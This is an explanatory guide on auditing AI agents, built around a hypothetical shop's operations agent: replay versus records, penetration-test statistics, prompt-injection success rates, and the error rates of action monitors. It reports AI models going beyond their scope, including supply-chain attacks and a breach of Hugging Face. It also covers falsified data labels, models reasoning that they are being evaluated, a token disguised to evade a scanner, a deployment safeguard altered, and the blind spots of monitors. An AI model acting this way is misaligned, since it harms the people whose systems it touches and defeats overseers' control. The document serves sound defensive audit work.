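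The opposing view comes from software engineering, where anyone can rebuild a program from its source code and check that the published version is the same. The page *reproducible agent trajectory* on Martin Monperrus's website applies this idea to agents. A reviewer who can repeat the recorded actions can check that they explain the result and detect a transcript invented afterwards. Some work can be replayed this way. Gonuguntla repeated 11,702 recorded commands in fresh, isolated copies of the coding environment, and 99.99% returned the same success or error code.

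Both views are right about different audit questions.

| Audit question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did an engineer approve the change before it took effect? | Reconstruction from records |
| Was the approval check off in March? | Reconstruction from records |
| Would the current policy have held the same call? | Replay of the policy decision |
| Would the corrected tool have stopped this incident? | Cut-point replay |
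| Do the recorded commands lead to the recorded result? | Running the commands again in a test copy |
| How often does the agent ask for too many connections? | Many fresh runs |
| Does the new model behave like the old one? | Fresh runs of both |

Recordings are usually enough to investigate a single past incident, provided that somebody checks them against a record the agent couldn't alter. A replay can't replace that check, because it would reproduce a model response the company invented just as faithfully as a real one. *Proof of Execution* (2026) therefore limits its guarantee to internal consistency. Even a large number of accurate recordings can't establish how an agent will behave in the future. To establish that, the auditor needs the live agent, a realistic test copy and permission to run it many times.

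### Why a replay cannot undo what happened

Going back to an earlier point in a log is easy. In ActiveGraph, for example, a user can fork a run at any event and continue it differently without paying again for the earlier model calls. The fork restores only the program's own state. It doesn't reverse the run's effects on the cloud provider, the mail server or customers.

Databases can cancel an unfinished group of changes as if it had never begun. Mandl and colleagues point out that workflows spanning several systems often can't do this. They rely instead on compensation, a second action that makes up for the first. At the shop, an engineer can set the limit back to 200, but that is a new change with its own consequences, and it doesn't recover the orders that failed in between. Restoring the whole database from a backup would remove every order that customers placed since the backup.

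For the same reason, researchers keep live tests away from real systems. Shah excludes tools with side effects, and Chawla and Koul advise pointing any destructive tool at a sandbox, an isolated copy where damage doesn't matter. At the shop, the copy also needs its own credentials, because a test that uses the real key could change the real database. Some actions, such as emailing customers' addresses to the wrong company, have no compensation. Mandl and colleagues conclude that such actions may need a check before they run.

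## Penetration tests when the same attack sometimes works and sometimes fails

Penetration tests of the shop's operations agent should also run in a sandbox with its own credentials. An attack that works on an agent once may fail later even though nobody has changed anything, whereas a tester who has broken into ordinary software can usually do it again with the same input. The testers therefore have to report how often each attack works and how precisely they know that rate.

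### What the testers attack

Much of what limits the operations agent lies outside the model, so the test has to cover the whole system.

| Part | What the testers try to find out |
|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions | Can the agent's keys do more than restart services and change database settings? Do they expire on time? |
| Text the agent reads | Can an instruction hidden in an error message, ticket or web page change what the agent does? |
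| Tools | Does each tool refuse values and targets outside its purpose? |
| Approval step | Can a database change take effect without an engineer's approval, or with a different value from the one approved? |
| Log | Does every attack leave a record, and can the agent alter or avoid that record? |

A prompt injection is a hostile instruction placed in text that a model reads. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI systems, calls it agent hijacking when an injection gets an agent to carry out the attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that injections can work because an agent's software generally has to combine the developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input, and nothing clearly separates the two.

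Weaknesses can be much more serious together than separately. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two new flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked them. Once the testers combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, they could control the computer systems available in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The combined attack worked about half the time. A team that tested only the model, or only the software around it, would probably have rated the flaws harmless.

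### Scope, rules, findings and retest

Before the test, the company and the testers agree on its scope: the systems, accounts and actions the testers may attack. At the shop, the scope would include the agent, its harness and a copy of the database, but not real customers or the cloud provider's own systems. The rules of engagement set out when the testers may work, who can stop them, and what they must do with any passwords or personal data they find. For an agent, the rules should also state how many times the testers will try each attack and whether the model provider's safeguards are on.

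A vague scope is more dangerous when an agent does the testing. OpenAI describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which agents were supposed to attack only certain simulated networks. AISI also gave them live internet access to download tools, but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use it. One of the models then acted outside the test, and AISI thinks the lack of explicit instructions may have contributed.

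When testers write up a finding about an agent, they need to record the versions of the model, instructions, tools and harness, the permissions in force, the number of attempts and successes, and the definition of success. The definition matters because the rate at which the agent asks for an unapproved change can be very different from the rate at which the database makes one. After the company fixes the problem, the testers repeat the attack in a retest.

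### How much a given number of attempts can show

Suppose the testers plant the same instruction 20 times and the agent makes an unapproved change three times. The attack success rate is 15%, but 20 attempts can't establish it precisely. A common way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion is Wilson's formula:

`( p + z^2/(2n) ± z * sqrt( p(1-p)/n + z^2/(4n^2) ) ) / ( 1 + z^2/n )`

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many teams repeated the same experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For three successes in 20 attempts, the interval runs from 5% to 36%. For a single failed attempt, it runs from 0% to 79%, so testers can infer almost nothing about the next attempt. After a single success, they can't tell whether the attack works nearly every time or only occasionally.

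When every attempt fails, the testers can calculate the highest success rate reasonably compatible with that result. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is `(1 - p)^n`. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which is about 3% after 100 failed attempts and about 1% after 300.

A 1% success rate is low only if the attacker gets few attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (`1 - 0.99^100`), and a 95% chance in 300. The shop's testers should therefore ask how often an outsider can send text that the operations agent will read. If an attacker can trigger an error message that the agent reads just by visiting the website, hundreds of attempts may take almost no effort.

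These formulas assume that the attempts are independent and that the testers decided beforehand how many to make. If they stop at the first success, a lucky early success makes the attack look more reliable than it is. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money, but the testers still have to choose the stopping rule before they see the results.

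### What repeated attempts found

CAISI tried five kinds of hijacking attack on agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The attackers' goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

The 80% is surprisingly low. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on every attempt, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. Some combinations of task and attack must have been much harder than others. The independence formula is right for a single attack with a stable success rate, but applying it to an average across different attacks can greatly exaggerate the risk.

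For this reason, CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each task as well as the average. A hijacked agent that runs a malicious program is a much bigger problem than one that sends a harmless email, and in CAISI's tests, getting the agent to run a malicious program was one of the attacks with a high success rate. The shop's engineers would learn very little about either "restart a service" or "change a customer's order" from an average of the two.

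OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model it released that September, also gives results by number of attempts. The AI testing company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its earlier competitions. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 8.5% could have two explanations. Each attempt in every scenario might have about a 0.6% chance of success, in which case 100 attempts would succeed in about 45% of scenarios. Or the attack might work almost every time in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, in which case more attempts would hardly help the attacker. The company could fix a few bad scenarios one by one, but a small weakness present in every scenario would need a control outside the model, such as the shop's approval step. Results per scenario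 would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

The system card also reports that, in OpenAI's own automated attacks, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so 0.21% still succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Attacks designed for the target

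A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers train their models to resist it. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time.

CAISI designed this experiment well. The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and measured them on other office tasks, so the 81% isn't just the result of fitting attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings. The model is now old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two rates is still a good reason not to treat a low rate from a fixed test as the risk from a determined attacker. Gray Swan's 8.5% also comes from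 a fixed set, so someone who spent a week studying Astra might do considerably better.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants succeeded against every model at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message to the user, so the share that produced a harmful action, concealed or not, may have been higher. Since a compromised agent can omit a harmful action from that message, the shop has another reason not to rely on it.

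These rates are averages over attempts by beginners and experts, many of them exploratory, so 0.5% isn't the chance that a skilled attacker gets through. The ranking of the models is more useful than the rates. CAISI found that more capable models weren't always more secure.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. If the shop switches to a cheaper, less resistant model, its old collection of successful attacks is a good first test. If it switches to a more resistant model, those attacks may all fail, which would show little about whether new attacks would work.

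### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. Before Astra's release, AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a simulated target to break into. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI was testing whether Astra would try a supply-chain attack by putting harmful code into software that other people use, even though that software was outside the exercise.

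According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI ran each starting situation five times, with a limit of 200 turns. It used the model's maximum reasoning effort and turned off the cyber safeguards. Other language models produced the results of the tool calls, and the model could not reach any real system.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed attack of this kind, compared with 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and none of GPT-5.5's. The article doesn't give run counts, so the table shows 95% intervals for three run counts that would produce these percentages.

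| Runs per model | Astra, 29.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 18% to 43% | 2% to 17% |
| 240 | 24% to 35% | 4% to 10% |
| 480 | 25% to 33% | 4% to 9% |

The intervals don't overlap even with 48 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two models.

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra. The model showed the behavior in 60 of 499 runs (12%, with an interval from 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The card came out on 3 September, 25 days before AISI's post, and mentions follow-up experiments, so the 29.2% may come from later runs or different starting situations. Anyone who quotes either figure should say which one it is.

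When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to two of 500, or 0.4%, with an interval from 0.1% to 1.4%. The rate fell by a factor of about 30. This is encouraging for companies that write clear instructions, but 0.4% is still too high if those instructions are the only protection for a working database.

These intervals are probably too narrow because runs from the same starting situation tend to resemble each other. If AISI ran each situation five times here too, the 499 runs came from only about 100 situations. Statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample size:

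`effective n = n / ( 1 + (m - 1) * r )`

Here m is the number of runs per situation, and r measures how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r were 0.5, the 499 runs would give only as much information as about 166 independent ones, and the interval for the 12% would widen to 8% to 18%. The shop's testers would learn more from 100 different planted texts with three attempts each than from three texts with 100 attempts each, unless they needed a precise rate for one attack.

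The model playing the user could also return to an earlier point in a run and try a different approach, and occasionally did. Such a run can contain more than one opportunity for an attack, so the rate per run is not quite the chance that one uninterrupted session goes wrong.

Astra often asked for permission before acting (81%), but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. According to Help Net Security, the automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and in some cases the model noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. At the shop, the harness holds the operations agent's call, so how the agent interprets a reply shouldn't matter. The testers should still check whether an automatic out-of-office message in the ticket system can count as an engineer's approval.

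AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results. Astra frequently reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the results would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But this explanation is only partly reassuring, because models from other developers have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their scope.

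A later study by AISI, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes carried out such attacks in simulation, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so most often. It reports a separate rate for each stage of an attack. The first two stages have no effects outside the exercise, and counting them as attacks would give a higher rate than counting only harmful code that reached its target. Claude Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for more text, so longer tests might have raised its rates.

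Some models that stopped wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope, and others wrote that it would meet practical obstacles. Both count as failed attacks, but an agent that stopped because of an obstacle might continue if it had administrator rights.

### When every test comes out clean

Detecting rare behavior takes far more runs than detecting common behavior. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. For Sol, 100 runs were enough to show that the problem was common, with a confidence interval of 27% to 46%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

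More runs don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. In 50.6% of Apollo's samples at maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

A clean result can also depend on which obstacle the testers chose. In one of OpenAI's tests, a second model had just refused to let the agent run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In a similar test, the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. If the shop's testers tried only the approval step, they could see no workarounds and still miss what the agent does when the database refuses its login.

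OpenAI also gave Astra the opening parts of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and let it continue each one. A monitor flagged 34 of them as serious. In one, Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that blocked deployments from unreviewed code. Nobody had planted an instruction in these tasks, so the testers need to give the operations agent ordinary work as well as attacks.

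### The tested system and the working system

Testers often turn off safeguards to learn what the model would do if those safeguards failed. But a success under these conditions doesn't show that an attacker could do the same to the working system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* acknowledges that the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behavior. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is better evidence about a product in use, because the team tested the released system with its protections on. The shop needs both kinds of test, with a separate success rate for each.

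In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. With 95% confidence, their true success rates are at least 78% and 76% respectively, so these runs don't establish that either model would succeed every time. A simulated network can also be easier or harder to attack than a real one, or differ in other ways.

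Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that limit the result. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no human defenders or cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. This makes the test too easy as a simulation of an outside attack. But starting inside the network is more realistic for an agent with administrator rights, and the shop's agent would also have valid credentials.

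Long tests are also expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 300 runs needed for an upper bound of 1% would cost about $50,000. A company will probably have to use many short tests for the approval step and a few long ones for complicated attacks, and accept wide intervals from the long ones. A limit on time or computing power favors the defender. AISI found that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise these limits, so a report of "no success in ten runs" should always include the budget for each run.

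### Retesting after a fix or a change

After a fix, the testers can calculate how many failed attempts in a row would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the attack still worked as often as before.

| Success rate before the fix | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Fourteen failures in a row are good evidence that an attack that used to succeed 20% of the time now succeeds less often, but the new rate could still be as high as 19%. The retest should also include variations on the attack, because a filter that recognizes only the original wording would pass a test that reuses it.

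Many changes to an agent make an old success rate unreliable, even if nobody meant to affect security. A new model is the most obvious, as the difference between Sol and Astra shows, but changes to the instructions can matter almost as much. In simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. For Astra, the same policy reduced the overall rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate for leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Such a small increase could be chance, but it shows why testers should repeat the whole set of tests after a change, not just the one the change was meant to improve.

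A new permission can make a known weakness more serious even if attacks succeed no more often. Suppose the testers found that planted text could make the operations agent restart a service in 2% of attempts, and the shop accepted that risk. If the shop later lets the agent delete old backups without approval, an attacker might use the same weakness to destroy data that nobody can restore. The shop should retest before it grants the permission.

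## Real-time checking of actions: figures from systems in use

A retest covers the agent only as it was that week, so the shop also needs a monitor, which is a rule or model that checks the agent's actions as they happen and either blocks them or raises an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates for monitors on their own coding agents. These figures are better evidence than laboratory results, but the companies measured most of them on their own products, and writing code is only partly like administering servers.

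### Before the action, minutes after it, or weeks later

At the shop, the harness can check the call for 400 connections before sending any command to the cloud provider. Only a check at this point can prevent the first harmful action, so it matters most for irreversible actions. The agent has to wait for the answer. A fixed rule takes almost no time, a model takes one model call, and an engineer may take several minutes. The checker also has little information, because the action has no results yet.

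An agent doesn't wait for a monitor that reads the run as it grows, so the monitor can stop later harmful actions but not the first. If the monitor took five minutes to respond, an agent making one call every five seconds would make 60 more calls in that time. This kind of monitor can also catch actions that are harmful only in combination. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that disguised an access token in several steps to get around a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not.

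Reviewing runs after they finish can reveal patterns across many of them, though it's too late to prevent anything in those runs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company searched millions of past runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the runs used to train the main model involved.

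| | Before the action | Within minutes | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prevent | The action itself | Further actions in the same run | Similar actions in later runs |
| Delay for the agent | Every checked action waits | None, unless the monitor pauses the run | None |
| Data needed | Proposed call, user's request, permissions and policy | The run so far, with results, as it happens | Complete transcripts and outside logs for the whole period |

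### Fixed rules and model-based judges

A fixed rule checks a call against something definite, such as the agent's permissions, a list of allowed targets or a spending limit. Like the shop's approval check, such a rule is easy to re-perform because it always gives the same result for the same call. A model-based judge is a language model that judges whether a call is acceptable. It can assess whether "fix the slow checkout" covers a change to the connection limit, which no list can do. But its output can vary for the same reasons as the agent's, so it may block a call one day and allow the same call the next.

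Systems in use combine fixed rules with a model that judges actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. The first covers tools that only read or search, along with actions the user has permanently allowed. The second covers changes to files inside the project, which people can review later through version control. Actions in these two tiers go ahead without being judged. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that these limits stay in force and that a model replaces only the human who approves exceptions to them.

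A fixed rule also makes the same mistake every time it applies. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all of these users had allowed either every command or a whole programming language, which in practice also allows every command. Auto mode suspends such permissions because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the judge.

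The log must record a judge's model version, instructions, input and answer, as it does for the agent. Shah and Kathrotia also propose that the harness mark every check as deterministic or model-based. They describe a compromise in which a model extracts facts from a call and a fixed rule decides. Companies that use Claude Code can edit the judge's lists of trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions, so the log must also record which version of those lists the judge used.

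Like the agent, the judge needs repeated tests, and retests after changes, on harmless calls as well as harmful ones. Many companies may not be ready for this. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

### What a 0.1% false-alarm rate costs

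Suppose a large company's agents carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor detects 95% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others:

`true alerts = 10 * 0.95 = 9.5`

`false alerts = 999,990 * 0.001 = about 1,000`

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. If each alert takes five minutes to review, a day's alerts take about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day. Detecting every harmful action would add only half an alert a day.

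The company could reduce the work with risk tiers, in which fixed rules let low-risk actions through without a check. Suppose low-risk actions make up 90% of the total and include none of the ten harmful ones. The company could also add a second, slower judge that re-examines each alert. Suppose this judge dismisses 95% of the false alerts but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the true ones.

| Method | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Harmful actions missed a day | Review time |
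|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for all actions | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 84 hours |
| Risk tiers | 100 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 hours |
| Two-stage review | 50 | 8.55 | 1.45 | 5 hours |
| Both | 5 | 8.55 | 1.45 | 1 hour |

Two-stage review saves about 79 hours a day but nearly triples the number of missed harmful actions. Risk tiers seem to add no misses, but only because of the assumption that no low-risk action is harmful. If one of the ten harmful actions were in the unchecked tier, the company would miss 1.45 a day with tiers alone, as many as with two-stage review.

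Alerts from real companies are also mostly false. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were genuine risks. That is about 16 false alerts for each real one, much better than in the example. However, the 5.8% figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions raised no alert.

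### How often Claude Code's judge is wrong

Anthropic's judge has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and blocks borderline actions, and the second reasons at more length about the actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
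| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and lost about 11% of the real cases that the first stage had caught. These figures are close to the assumptions in the example above.

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures for an operations agent, but with only 52 cases its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The judge might miss those more often. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 ordinary actions were harmless.

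A false alarm is much less disruptive here than in the example, because the refusal goes back to the agent, which usually finds a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands over to a human. If each check had an independent 17% chance of allowing a harmful call, an agent that kept repeating the call would have a 43% chance of getting it through within three attempts (`1 - 0.83^3`).

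The judge's errors are probably correlated. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. A judge that misreads such a request once will probably misread it again, so varied requests make a better test here too.

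Anthropic's judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the judge did worse on the overeager actions. When the judge received only the agent's calls, it missed fewer harmful actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested. The drawback of leaving out explanations and results is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

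### Two later tests with very different results

An outside test of auto mode found far more errors. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) summarizes the test, which used 128 scenarios based on four administrative tasks, such as restarting a service. The testers varied how specific each request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%).

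Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the judge, which missed 70.3% of the harmful ones among them. These numbers imply that a fixed rule let another 51 harmful actions through without sending them to the judge, so an unchecked tier can be a large source of misses. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled the actions, and humans verified the labels. The scenarios were artificial and more than half of the actions were harmful, so the 81% miss rate doesn't describe ordinary use. But the tasks resemble the shop's more closely than Anthropic's employee traffic does, so I would not assume a miss rate near 17% for the operations agent.

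In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so the two together would have stopped 943. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

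The correct answers are unusually clear in this study because the researchers planted the commands. But the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and engineers looking after their own company's database might be more careful. The study also didn't measure how often either reviewer blocked something harmless.

Anthropic's data from real use shows a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. The company had a model regrade sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sample contains only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for all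 use.

Tests with deliberate attacks give different rates again. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. The judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never saw, which makes the improvement more convincing. Another outside evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, found that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

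Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but people seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The shop's engineers are probably more useful if they approve a few database changes a day than if they also have to approve every restart.

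### How much OpenAI's reviewer sees

OpenAI's equivalent reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

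The reviewer saw only 7.2% of all actions. That may be reasonable for a coding agent, since the sandbox limits what the other actions can do. Every restart and database change by the shop's operations agent takes effect outside a sandbox, so a similar reviewer would have to check nearly every action that matters.

| What Trębacz and colleagues measured | Result | How they set the true answer |
|---|---|---|
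| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% | Users had approved the same requests |
| Overeager actions refused | 90.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Actions caused by prompt injection refused | 99.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Runs in a hard monitoring test with at least one refusal | 96.1% | Labels in the test |

The first result shows that the reviewer rarely gets in the way. It doesn't show that the reviewer's decisions are correct, because users approve nearly everything. The prompt-injection figure covers three categories of attack and falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to refuse. An auditor of a privileged agent may disagree, because deletion is one of the main risks.

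The tests used synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions, so the results don't give a miss rate for deployed use. The developers' own red-teaming also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The developers warn that the reviewer can't guarantee security and doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could act inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless.

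### Monitoring whole runs inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors what its own agents do during long runs. It says it had long checked the written reasoning of its internal coding agents but paid less attention to research workloads. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a research environment. OpenAI's incident report gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the earlier monitoring, so the main lesson is that even a good monitor can't flag runs it doesn't check.

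For one long-running research model, OpenAI had already added a monitor that reads the whole run, can pause it and alerts the user. To test it, the company recreated a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It gives no counts, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat the same action in a recreated situation, so a run in which the monitor flagged nothing could mean that the model behaved well that time.

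One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before running. Run with administrator rights on the shop's servers, the same command could take down the checkout. The shop should therefore rate a miss by what the agent's permissions would have allowed as well as what happened.

### OpenAI's targets after the breach

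Since the breach, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

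The first 30 minutes start when the system flags the activity, not when the agent acts, so the target doesn't limit how long a harmful run can continue unnoticed. If both periods run in full, the pause comes an hour after the flag. The shop's agent could make another 720 calls in that hour, so the shop would still need a check before each irreversible action.

The pause rule stops the agent when there is doubt, which is sensible for an agent with dangerous access but practical only if severe alerts are rare. If a team took 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 false alerts in the earlier example, it would need 500 hours a day. OpenAI applies the rule only to the most severe alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* also describes a staged review that combines classifiers that read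 the model's internal activity with several stages of automated investigation.

OpenAI claims that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the incident. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests. They are plausible because the agents acted over several days and often wrote openly about what they were doing.

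However, OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when its staff already knew what to look for. It also doesn't report how many alerts the monitor would have raised about harmless runs that week. This matters because a monitor that paged staff about every run would have given more than a day's warning too. A stronger test would apply a frozen version of the monitor to all of that week's runs and have an outside reviewer count the true and false alerts.

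The result may not hold for newer models either. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A judge that reads only requests and actions, like Anthropic's, doesn't depend on the reasoning.

Paging the staff earlier would have helped only if they had then stopped the run. In late June, a security tool had already alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls the security team negligent for not adding enough monitoring when it knew agents were exploiting an internal software server. The shop's auditors should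 therefore send an unannounced test alert at night and time how long the staff take to pause the agent.

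## Case reports: what the logs showed after agents entered real systems

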